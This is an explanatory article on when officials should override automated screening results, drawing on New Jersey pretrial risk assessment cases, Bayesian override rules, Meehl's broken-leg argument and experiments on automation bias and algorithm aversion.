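# Human override of automated screening results in high-stakes decisions

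## What counts as overriding a passing check

Courts, banks, airports and benefit offices use screening tools to sort people or things by whether they need closer attention. Some tools act alone, as a spam filter does. Where a mistake can deprive someone of their liberty or livelihood, an official often makes the final decision and treats the tool's output as advice. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of a bank employee who decides on a loan after an AI system has assessed the customer's credit.

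A passing result, or pass, is an output that classifies a person as low-risk, eligible or clear and recommends no adverse action. A flag is an output that recommends adverse action or a closer look. An official makes an adverse override by detaining, refusing or flagging someone despite a pass, and a lenient override by releasing or approving someone despite a flag.

### From record to decision

On 8 January 2020, police in New Jersey arrested Juan Molchor and Jose Rios over a fight at a party. The two had allegedly hit a man they knew with beer bottles and damaged two cars as they left. Neither had a prior conviction, a pending charge or a missed court date. New Jersey's courts use a risk assessment tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) before trial. Both men scored 1 out of 6, the lowest level, for failure to appear in court and 2 out of 6 for new criminal activity. Pretrial Services,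 the court staff who prepare the assessment, recommended release with monthly reporting.

The prosecutor asked for detention on the ground that the men were undocumented immigrants, but offered no evidence that immigration authorities were interested in either man. The judge detained both. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court's review of the case, *State v. Oscar Lopez-Carrera* (2021), the judge also mentioned the seriousness of the charges and possible contact with the victim. But each written order gave only one finding, that the defendant "is an illegal alien", and the judge said both men would likely have been released if not for their immigration status. An appeals court reversed the orders, and both men were released on conditions in July after new hearings.

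The philanthropy Arnold Ventures built the PSA from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to the University of New Mexico's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018) describes how New Jersey uses the tool after an arrest. The tool takes nine inputs: the defendant's age, whether the charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, three kinds of earlier conviction, recent and older failures to appear, and past jail sentences of fourteen days or more. A formula turns these into the two scores and a separate warning for violence. A matrix called the Decision Making Framework then combines the scores with the current charge to produce a recommendation, ranging from release through several levels of monitoring to no release.

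People chose the thresholds in that matrix. The court quotes the state judiciary's statement that the framework reflects "the risk that the criminal justice system is willing to tolerate". The judge decides last and must explain any departure from the recommendation. The judge may also weigh the strength of the evidence, family ties, employment and length of residence, none of which is among the nine inputs. Facts like these, which the human can see but the tool does not use, are called private information.

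### The four outcomes

A pass or a flag, followed or overridden, gives four combinations, each with its own possible error.

| Outcome | Example | Error it can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Pass followed | Mascareno-Haidle, released | The defendant absconds or reoffends |
| Pass overridden (adverse override) | Molchor and Rios, detained | The court jails someone who would have come back and kept the law |
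| Flag followed | Travis, detained | The court jails someone who would have come back and kept the law |
| Flag overridden (lenient override) | Westbrook, released | The defendant absconds or reoffends |

In *New Mexico v. Mascareno-Haidle*, as published by Justia, the PSA result favoured release, but prosecutors sought detention anyway. The judge thought the allegations were "inherently dangerous" but found that the state had not proved its case for detention, and followed the PSA result.

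The other two cases are less clear-cut. Hassan Travis, charged with first-degree robbery after a shooting in Newark, scored 1 out of 6, the lowest score, on both scales. The New Jersey framework recommends against release for that charge whatever the score, so Travis was flagged, and the judge detained him. Michael Westbrook, charged with murder, had the same scores and was flagged only because of the charge. His judge released him after hearing evidence of self-defence and strong local ties, and the Superior Court of New Jersey upheld the release in *State of New Jersey v. Michael A. Westbrook* (2023).

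A researcher who compared decisions only with scores would record an adverse override for Travis and a followed pass for Westbrook, the reverse of what the table shows. The recommendation is the more natural baseline because the judge receives it and must respond to it. Still, a published override rate means little unless readers know whether its compilers used the recommendation or the score as the baseline.

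The errors also differ in how easy they are to detect. Court records show when a released defendant fails to appear, but a jailed defendant has no opportunity to fail, so the records can't show that a detention was needless. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018), a statistical study of bail decisions, treats this as the central obstacle to judging whether a different release policy would do better. The appeals judges in Westbrook's case could note that he had neither absconded nor offended in the two months since his release, but nobody can observe how Molchor and Rios would have behaved if they had been free during the months they spent in jail.

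### Following too readily, and too reluctantly

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output while discounting contrary information. In the usual formal definition, from Mosier and colleagues, people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software). The definition covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. In a commission error, someone acts on a wrong flag or recommendation despite available contrary evidence.

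*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants wrote prescriptions using software that warns of dangerous ones. When the software failed to warn them, they missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than participants without the software. Some also acted on warnings that were clinically wrong.

Writers on law often use the term "automation bias" more loosely. Zuiderveen Borgesius defines it as the tendency to believe computers or follow their advice, which would include an official who follows a good tool for good reasons. The narrower definition is more useful here because it excludes justified agreement. A bad outcome after a pass does not by itself show automation bias, since the file may have held nothing that a careful reader would have caught. Attention partly explains the bias. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of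 automation* (2010), found that people grow complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite of excessive trust. The paper that named it, cited in *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to a recidivism tool, is titled "People erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err". Because the avoidance must be erroneous, an official who rejects a tool's advice because of something the tool could not have known is not showing aversion. The judge who jailed Molchor and Rios was reacting to their immigration status and made no recorded complaint about the PSA. Lawmakers have so far worried more about excessive trust. The EU's AI Act requires that human overseers of high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this is the only psychological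 bias the Act names.

Researchers who study alarms distinguish two ways an operator can depend on a tool. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, define compliance as what the operator does when the automation diagnoses a problem, and reliance as what the operator does when it diagnoses none. A pass is equivalent to a silent alarm, so an adverse override is a failure to rely, and evidence about how people respond to alarms bears on it only indirectly.

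In one experiment, 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge for system failures, which occurred on half the trials. One group worked unaided, and the others had an aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Students with the perfect aid accepted 93% of its correct silences, when it rightly signaled no failure. Students with the miss-prone aid accepted 82% and reported a failure on the other 18%, but they accepted only 5% of its wrong silences. Their distrust was sensible, because 32 of that aid's 72 silences came during a real failure and the gauge gave good evidence of it.

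The group whose aid was prone to false alarms could safely trust its silence, because the aid never missed a failure. The students accepted that silence 92% of the time, yet even on trials with no alarm their tracking was worse than the perfect-aid group's. Dixon and colleagues took this as a sign that the students kept looking at the gauge. Too many false alarms had weakened reliance as well as compliance, and *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) likewise concluded that the two are separate but related forms of trust. These results may not apply in a courtroom. The groups had only about eight students each, and the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether they had been right, while a judge who detains someone gets no such feedback.

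### What a pass tells an official

Whether it is wise to distrust a pass depends on how often passes are wrong, which depends on the tool and the people it screens. The base rate is the share of people who have the outcome before any screening. In the US dataset that *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) uses, 29.8% of defendants violated the terms of their release. Suppose a hypothetical tool screens 1,000 defendants with that base rate, rounded to 30%.

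| | Violated terms | Kept terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 180 | 210 | 390 |
| Pass | 120 | 490 | 610 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of violators the tool flags, here 180 of 300, or 60%. Specificity is the share of non-violators it passes, here 490 of 700, or 70%. A stricter threshold would flag more violators but also more non-violators.

AUC measures how well a tool ranks people, without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome ranks above a randomly chosen person without it. This tool flags the violator and passes the other person with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Both get the same result with probability 0.46, and these ties count as half, adding 0.23. The AUC is therefore 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

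Of the 610 people who pass, 120 go on to violate their terms, or about 20%. A pass lowers the estimated risk from 30% to 20%, which is useful but far from proof of safety. If the same tool screened a population with a base rate of 5%, about 3% of those who passed would go on to violate their terms. An official who is told only that someone passed cannot tell whether the remaining risk is 20% or 3%. Starting from these figures, Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how strong a contrary sign must be to outweigh a pass.

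### Three disputes under one name

Officials who depart from a recommendation may be disputing different things. Sometimes they think the estimate is wrong, a dispute that better evidence can in principle settle. Jonathan Mercedes, whom police suspected of a road-rage shooting and later arrested with heroin in his car, scored 5 and 6 out of 6 on the drug charges, partly because the assessment counted the shooting as a charge already pending at the time of the drug offence. His judge noticed that police had not yet arrested him for the shooting at that time, disregarded the pending-charge flag and ordered his release, but suspended the order while the state appealed. The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed that the assessment was mistaken about the pending charge. It also found that the judge had treated two drug convictions as one without good reason and had apparently given little weight to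 nine missed court dates, and it sent the case back with the release still on hold.

A second sort of dispute is about how much risk is acceptable, not whether the estimate is right. Joseph Shepard, reporting for the *Davis Vanguard*, a Californian news site, describes a hearing at which a probation officer called a defendant with a score of 10 suitable for release. The officer conceded that the risk of non-appearance was elevated but said it fell within the range for release. The judge questioned recommending release with so high a score, and refused it. (The lawyer who opposed release also argued that the defendant would certainly not appear, so the facts were in dispute too.) A validation study cannot settle who was right about the range. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports a consensus that courts should avoid jailing people before trial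 unless the risks of release are sufficiently high, but leaves the judge to decide what is sufficient. The consequences of an adverse override for the person also matter. A bail hearing can put the defendant in jail, whereas an airport screener's suspicion leads to a second search of the bag, according to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*.

In other cases, a fixed policy excludes a class of people whatever their score, as the New Jersey framework does for first-degree robbery. Nobody has judged the individual, and the tool's accuracy is irrelevant. Such a policy can be part of the recommendation, as it was for Travis, or an official can apply one informally after a person passes.

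The detention of Molchor and Rios is hard to place among these. The prosecutor presented immigration status as a fact about flight risk, but in the orders the judge treated it as sufficient in itself, like an exclusion. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that status alone could not decide whether to detain someone, and directed judges to consider particulars such as how long a person had lived in the state and whether they had family there. In the companion case, Oscar Lopez-Carrera passed the screening with the lowest score on both scales. He went straight from county jail into immigration custody, and the federal government deported him to Guatemala before his trial. None of the nine inputs to his score, which estimated what he would choose to do, concerned possible government action against him.

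## When a weaker signal should outweigh a pass

An official's private information may be only a nervous manner or an inconsistent story. Such cues are usually weak signals, meaning they separate risky people from safe ones less well than the tool does. An official can still be right to act on one after a pass, depending on how much risk the pass leaves, how strongly the signal points to risk, and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

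### The override rule

The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the number of risky people in a group divided by the number of safe ones. The hypothetical tool passed 120 defendants who were violators and 490 who were not, so the odds of risk in that group were 120/490, or about 0.24.

A signal's likelihood ratio is how many times more common it is among risky people than among safe ones. If 40% of risky people and 10% of safe people give evasive answers, an evasive answer has a likelihood ratio of 4. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing a signal are the odds before it multiplied by its likelihood ratio. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, applies the same multiplication to a series of tests. For a defendant who passes and then answers evasively, the odds of a violation are 120/490 × 4, or about 0.98. Counting people gives the same odds, since 48 of the 120 violators and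 49 of the 490 others would answer evasively.

Whether to act at those odds depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that the person is risky, W the cost of acting against a safe person, and M the cost of a miss. Acting is a mistake only if the person is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × W. Leaving the person alone is a mistake only if the person is risky, so its expected cost is p × M. Acting is cheaper when p/(1 − p), which is the odds of risk, exceeds W/M. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, use the same cut-off for a judge deciding on bail, written as a probability, W/(W + M). An official should therefore override a pass when

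odds of risk after the pass × likelihood ratio of the signal > W/M.

Few officials could say offhand what W/M is for them. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, work out a doctor's ratio from the lowest risk at which the doctor would act. A doctor who would order a prostate biopsy once the risk of aggressive cancer reaches 10% acts at odds of 1 to 9, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. With a threshold of 20%, a miss is four times worse (*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*). A judge could also name the risk at which they would detain someone, but this would be harder, because both medical errors harm the patient, whereas a needless detention harms the defendant and a release that goes wrong often harms somebody else.

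### One hunch in two settings

Suppose tools in two places each screen 100,000 people, and officials in both places have a hunch about 40% of the risky people and 10% of the safe ones. *Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus*, a review of tests for a brain disorder, explains that likelihood ratios are largely independent of how common a condition is, so it is reasonable to use the same ratio for the hunch in both places.

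| | Rare-risk example | Common-risk example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% | 20% |
| Tool's sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Tool's specificity | 90% | 70% |
| Risky people who pass | 100 | 8,000 |
| Safe people who pass | 89,100 | 56,000 |
| Risky people who pass but prompt the hunch | 40 | 3,200 |
| Safe people who pass but prompt the hunch | 8,910 | 5,600 |
| How many times worse a miss must be than a wrongful stop | 223 | 1.75 |

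In the rare-risk example, 1,000 people are risky and 99,000 are safe. The tool passes 100 of the risky people and 89,100 of the safe ones, so the odds that someone who passed is risky are 1 to 891. The hunch raises those odds to about 1 to 223. An official who overrode a pass whenever they had the hunch would catch 40 risky people and stop 8,910 safe ones, which is worth doing only if a miss is more than about 223 times as bad as a wrongful stop.

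In the common-risk example, 20,000 people are risky, and the tool passes 8,000 of them along with 56,000 safe people. The odds that someone who passes is risky are 1 to 7, and the hunch raises them to 4 to 7. Overriding passes on the hunch catches 3,200 risky people and stops 5,600 safe ones, so it is justified if missing a risky person is at least 1.75 times as bad as stopping a safe one.

The required cost ratio is about 127 times higher in the rare-risk example than in the common-risk one. Most of that gap comes from the base rate. Before any screening, the odds of risk are 1 to 99 in the rare-risk example and 1 to 4 in the common-risk one, a 25-fold difference. The rest comes from how much a pass lowers those odds, which depends on its likelihood ratio, the share of risky people who pass divided by the share of safe people who pass. For the accurate tool in the rare-risk example, this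 is 10%/90%, so a pass cuts the odds ninefold. For the cruder tool in the common-risk example, it is 40%/70%, so a pass cuts the odds by less than half.

The hunch multiplies the odds by 4, which is enough to outweigh a pass from the cruder tool but not one from the accurate tool. Someone with both a pass and a hunch has a risk of 36% with the cruder tool, where the average is 20%, and about 0.45% with the accurate tool, where the average is 1%. *Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison*, a study of tests for a plant disease, describes likelihood ratios between 2 and 5, the range that includes this hunch, as making small but sometimes important changes.

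The official's hunch is the weaker signal only in the rare-risk example, where its AUC is 0.65 and the accurate tool's is 0.90. In the common-risk example, the hunch and the cruder tool both have an AUC of 0.65. The override helps there partly because the hunch is as good a signal as the tool's result.

The hunch also stops mattering if a miss is harmful enough. In the common-risk example, the odds that someone who passes without prompting a hunch is risky are still 1 to 10.5. If a miss were more than 10.5 times as harmful as a wrongful stop, officials should stop everyone who passes. The remedy would then be to make the tool's threshold stricter.

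Officials may also have a milder option than detention or refusal. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) set two thresholds for physicians, who would do nothing at low risk, order a test at medium risk and treat without testing at high risk. Similarly, a 0.45% risk cannot justify months in jail unless a miss would be catastrophic, but it may justify a few more questions or a second bag search. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical cancer test, as accurate as this hunch, for a group of men of whom 10% have aggressive cancer. For a doctor who orders a biopsy at a 10% risk, their formula gives the test a net benefit of 0.03, equivalent to finding three cancers per hundred men with no unnecessary biopsies.

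### When the multiplication fails

Multiplying the odds after a pass by a signal's likelihood ratio is valid only if the signal adds new information. A judge who overrides a low PSA score because the defendant has missed court before is using a fact the score already includes. Suppose the tool in the common-risk example had already weighted evasive answers correctly. The odds for someone who passed would stay at 1 to 7, a risk of 12.5%, but an official who counted the answers again would put the risk at 36%. The judge who detained Molchor and Rios mentioned the seriousness of the charges, which New Jersey's recommendation already reflected.

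An official may still be right to raise a fact the tool has already scored if the tool has it wrong, as with Jonathan Mercedes's pending charge, or gives it too little weight. The official should then work out how much correcting the error changes the tool's estimate, instead of multiplying the odds by the fact's full likelihood ratio.

A signal can also overlap with the tool's result without being one of its inputs. The multiplication assumes conditional independence. Here, that means a risky person is equally likely to prompt the hunch whether the tool passed or flagged them, and the same is true for a safe person. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that repeating even a poor test eventually gives an accurate diagnosis, but only if the repetitions are independent in this sense.

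Hunches may well fail that condition, since a risky person who looks unremarkable on paper may look unremarkable in person too. When two medical tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among people the first passed, according to *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*. If only 20% of the risky people who pass in the common-risk example prompted the hunch, overriding would catch 1,600 of them and still wrongly stop 5,600 others. To justify overriding, missing a risky person would then have to be 3.5 times as bad as a wrongful stop, twice the earlier ratio. If only 10% prompted it, the hunch would be worthless.

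Dependence between a signal and the tool can also make the signal worth more after a pass than its overall likelihood ratio suggests. This happens when the signal appears mostly in the risky people whom the tool misses. Officials therefore need to know how a signal performs among people who have passed. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* makes a similar point about medicine, where measuring the dependence between tests becomes more important if only some patients go on to the next one.

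The tool's sensitivity and specificity may also be wrong for the people the official is screening, because those figures come from the population it was tested on. Suppose the accurate tool were used in a place where 5% of people were risky, and it caught only half of them. It would pass 2,500 risky people, and the cost ratio needed to justify the hunch would fall from 223 to about 9. A good AUC does not rule this out. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing all of a model's risk estimates by ten leaves its AUC unchanged, even though a patient at 40% risk would then get an estimate of 4%.

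Doubts about a tool make a pass weaker evidence without making an official's hunch more reliable. Officials seldom have a measured likelihood ratio for their hunches. If the true ratio is 1, overriding a pass because of a hunch amounts to stopping people at random, however bad the tool is.

### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known argument for occasional overrides in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who then learns that he has just broken his leg should override the prediction, because the injury is easy to verify, bears directly on the outcome, and is too rare for the formula's makers to have included it.

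Meehl otherwise strongly favoured formulas. By 1954 about twenty studies had compared statistical prediction with clinicians' informal judgement, and the statistics had done at least as well in every one. The psychologist Gordon Allport had objected in 1942 that if 80% of a group of delinquents reoffend, it does not follow that a particular member has an 80% chance of doing so. If all the causes were known, he argued, that person would be certain to reoffend or certain not to. Meehl accepted that every case is unique. But an official who does not know all the causes has to rely on frequencies, and uniqueness alone gives no reason to raise or lower an estimate.

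Under the override rule, a broken leg is a signal with a very large likelihood ratio. For example, a signal that appears in 1% of risky people and 0.01% of safe people has a likelihood ratio of 100, but its AUC is barely above 0.5 because it is absent in nearly everyone. Among the people who pass in the rare-risk example, it would flag 1 risky person and about 9 safe ones, so overriding their passes would be justified if a miss were more than about 9 times as bad as a wrongful stop. A signal that is far weaker than the tool overall can therefore still be a good reason to override a pass when it appears.

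Oscar Lopez-Carrera's transfer into immigration custody was close to a "broken leg" (a rare fact that justifies overriding a statistical prediction), at least for predicting whether he would appear for trial. The undocumented status of Molchor and Rios was not close to one, because the prosecutor had no evidence that immigration authorities were interested in them.

The standard reply, which Meehl accepted, is that people see broken legs too often. Suppose an official in the rare-risk example also mistakes some ordinary oddity for a broken leg in 1% of the people who pass. That adds 1 risky person and 891 safe ones, and raises the required cost ratio from 9 to about 450, twice the ratio for the original hunch. Officials have many chances to make this mistake. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) opens with the example of Pennsylvania, where prisoners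 are considered for parole after serving half of a maximum sentence of two years or more. Each has served at least a year, in which a reader of the file could find an exception.

Court records offer the most direct evidence on how well judges pick their exceptions, but an experiment suggests that people can pick them well when the exception is unmistakable. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) ran an online hiring game with 1,083 people. Each participant judged 25 fictional applicants, knowing which job each had applied for but not the applicant's personality type. The algorithm used only the personality type. Every engineering applicant was a good hire, compared with 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants, so the job alone was enough to identify an engineering applicant as a good hire.

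Participants without advice chose correctly 69.5% of the time. With advice from an algorithm designed to make the best decisions on its own, they reached 76.2%, about the same as that algorithm would have achieved alone. The researchers designed a second algorithm assuming that participants would not need help with engineers. It recommended rejecting one personality type that the first algorithm recommended hiring, so it was wrong about every engineer of that type. Participants could override it in those cases, and with its advice they chose correctly 81.6% of the time.

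The game was easier than real screening because a chart showed participants how job and personality type combined to make a good hire, and nobody blamed them for mistakes. They still fell well short of the 96% they could have achieved by using the best advice perfectly. The results for the 376 participants who got a question about their algorithm wrong were too noisy to interpret. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 earlier studies, only 16 of which found that people with algorithmic help outperformed both unaided people and the algorithm alone.

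### Blame and defaults

So far, W and M have stood for the harm to everyone affected. Officials may feel these harms differently, because the public can see when a release goes wrong but not when a detention was needless. McLaughlin and Spiess describe the same asymmetry among doctors, who risk a lawsuit for a missed diagnosis but little for an unnecessary test, and among hiring managers, whose rejected applicants never get to show how well they would have worked.

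This asymmetry can reverse a decision. In the common-risk example, a pass and a hunch together leave the odds at 4 to 7. If both errors are equally harmful to society, the official should follow the pass, because the odds are below even. But an official who minds a miss twice as much as a wrongful stop will override the pass, because the odds are above 1 to 2. The same official would follow the pass in the rare-risk example, where the odds are only 1 to 223. A moderate fear of blame is therefore more likely to cause a wrong override when a lot of risk remains after a pass.

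A recommendation can have the opposite effect by acting as a default that the official is reluctant to reject. In the 2022 model, the official feels an extra loss, D, for wrongly going against the recommendation, so the recommendation changes preferences as well as beliefs. After a pass, a wrongful stop feels like a loss of W + D, and the official overrides only if the odds exceed (W + D)/M. After a flag, the extra loss applies to a release that goes wrong, and the official releases only if the odds are no higher than W/(M + D).

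McLaughlin and Spiess trace the extra loss to two possible sources, which affect passes differently. The psychological source is loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more than equal gains, with both measured from the recommendation. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, a pass doubles the odds an official needs before detaining someone, and a flag halves them. Officials would then follow both too closely. The institutional source is the fear of audits and public criticism after a bad outcome. A needless detention produces no visible bad outcome, so this fear mostly affects officials who release people against a flag. It makes flags hard to reject but leaves passes easy to reject. Albright's 2023 study of bail decisions, which McLaughlin and Spiess cite, found that recommendations change how judges weigh risks.

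A simple case from the 2022 paper shows why a judge should not follow a screening tool too closely. A defendant's risk has two parts, one that only the judge can see and one that only the tool can measure. Each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the defendant absconds or reoffends if they add up to 1 or more. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a judge working alone should detain anyone whose visible part exceeds 0.5, and will be wrong 25% of the time. If the tool passes everyone whose hidden part is 0.5 or less and flags the rest, the judge should detain a defendant with a pass only if the visible part exceeds 0.75, and one with a flag if it exceeds 0.25. This halves the error rate to 12.5%.

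If wrongly rejecting a pass feels twice as bad as any other error, the judge overrides a pass only when the visible part exceeds 0.83, and the error rate rises slightly, to 13.2%. A judge who wanted never to err by overriding a recommendation would follow them all, and the error rate would return to 25%, no better than without the tool. McLaughlin and Spiess show that in other settings, a recommendation can make decisions worse than they would be without one.

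All this assumes that the official otherwise shares society's view of the costs. If not, McLaughlin and Spiess note, attachment to a recommendation may improve decisions. If the official who counts a miss double also counts a wrongful stop double when it goes against a pass, the two distortions cancel, and the official detains only at odds above 1, as society would want. Fear of an audit cannot produce this effect as long as needless detentions stay hidden.

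Some rules burden every override, right or wrong, such as New Jersey's requirement that judges explain any departure from the recommendation. This burden does not depend on anyone discovering a mistake. Adding a fixed burden to each override in the model makes officials less willing to override, but if it is large enough, they will follow a recommendation they know is wrong.

McLaughlin and Spiess also suggest that tools should sometimes make no recommendation. In their two-part example, a tool advising a judge with no attachment to recommendations would do best to pass the lowest third of cases, flag the highest third and give no advice on the middle third. The judge would then know that the middle cases were borderline and would have no default to reject. An official who sees only a pass or a flag cannot tell whether someone who passed was far below the threshold or just under it, and the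 same hunch should count for much more if the person was just under it.

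## Laboratory experiments on automation bias

It is hard to tell from court or benefit records whether an official who followed a wrong recommendation had good evidence against it. In a laboratory, researchers can plant errors in a tool's recommendations, give participants evidence that contradicts those errors, and count how often participants follow the tool anyway.

### Students in a flight simulator

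The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared how people flew a simple simulator with and without a computer monitoring the instruments for them. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

Eighty students each completed eight flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into the red. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could miss events or give bad instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events (equivalent to wrong passes) and gave wrong instructions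 on six other occasions (equivalent to wrong flags).

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions obeyed, of 6 | 3.9 | not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

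The aid still helped overall, as students gave about 11 more correct responses with it on events where it was right and about 6 fewer where it was wrong. At those rates, it would have stopped being useful if it had been wrong on about one event in five, although students might well have trusted a worse aid less. Skitka and colleagues write in their abstract that participants without automation outperformed those with it, which is true for the events the aid missed but not for all 100 events.

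The students thought the aid was fallible. They guessed on average that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Students who thought the aid made more mistakes tended to make fewer errors themselves, perhaps because they checked it more. Their own errors could also have affected their estimates, since a student who obeyed a wrong instruction without checking would never learn that it was wrong. Students who said the aid let them hand over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's later finding about competing demands on attention, because the joystick task needed constant effort.

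Trained pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit computer falsely announced an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although they could have checked five other indicators of fire. Afterwards they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots who described their decisions were also likely to "remember" seeing cues that had not been there. An official's later account of what they checked may therefore be unreliable.

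Later research treated the bias more as a product of circumstances than as a fixed habit. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), citing Goddard and colleagues (2014), write in *Bias in the Loop* that task difficulty and knowledge of the tool influence whether people trust it too much or too little. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a tool's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift. Checking a reliable tool less is partly sensible, since checks seldom find errors.

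The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence on AI risks, extends the concept of automation bias from older automation to AI, citing evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. It describes people's preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of the bias. The size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether users are accountable for the result.

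### Does expertise protect people?

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

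Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the automated suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misrated most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Because the comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, part of the gap may reflect help from the right ones rather than harm from the wrong ones.

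Other evidence gives expertise a larger role. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed experiments in which an AI explained its advice, and counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs and gave them unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias had experts doing tasks that matched their work. Some studies of experts at familiar tasks did find bias, but the evidence for it was much weaker.

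The survey attributes the bias to participants having nothing at stake, and so little reason to review advice properly. This cannot fully explain it, because Dratsch's radiologists were experts at a familiar task. The difficulty of the task may also matter. Most of the studies that found bias asked for predictions, which are hard to make and which participants cannot check against the file. Even an experienced judge has the same problem when predicting whether a defendant will return to court.

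Experts also follow wrong advice from current AI systems. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports a randomised trial in which physicians using a state-of-the-art language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnostic reasoning, even when the model was wrong. Language models might make the bias worse because fluent answers can sound more certain than they should. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as plausible but not directly tested in the studies it covers.

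### Hiring, lending and selective adherence

Experiments on hiring and lending more closely resemble decisions that deny people something. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The applicants were drawn from 528 members of the public who had done timed sums and played a game in which they could return or keep money someone had lent them. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and was paid according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

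One group of professionals chose without help. A second saw grades from a "generic" tool that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. A third saw grades from a "fair" tool that used neither. The researchers told participants which kind of tool they had.

The professionals followed the discriminatory tool as readily as the fair one, but followed neither very closely. Even when a tool's overall grade for one applicant was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the tool. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

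The tools still changed who got the job or loan. Professionals without a tool favoured women, those with the fair tool favoured neither sex, and those with the generic tool favoured men. A discriminatory tool can therefore harm a group even if officials often reject its advice. In the Commission's own summary of the study, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

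Participants in a University of Washington experiment relied on a tool much more heavily. They chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally well qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. Participants chose once without advice and then with advice from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, as HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes. The researchers based its biases on their 2024 study of three common AI systems. Without advice, participants chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. With a biased tool, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models.

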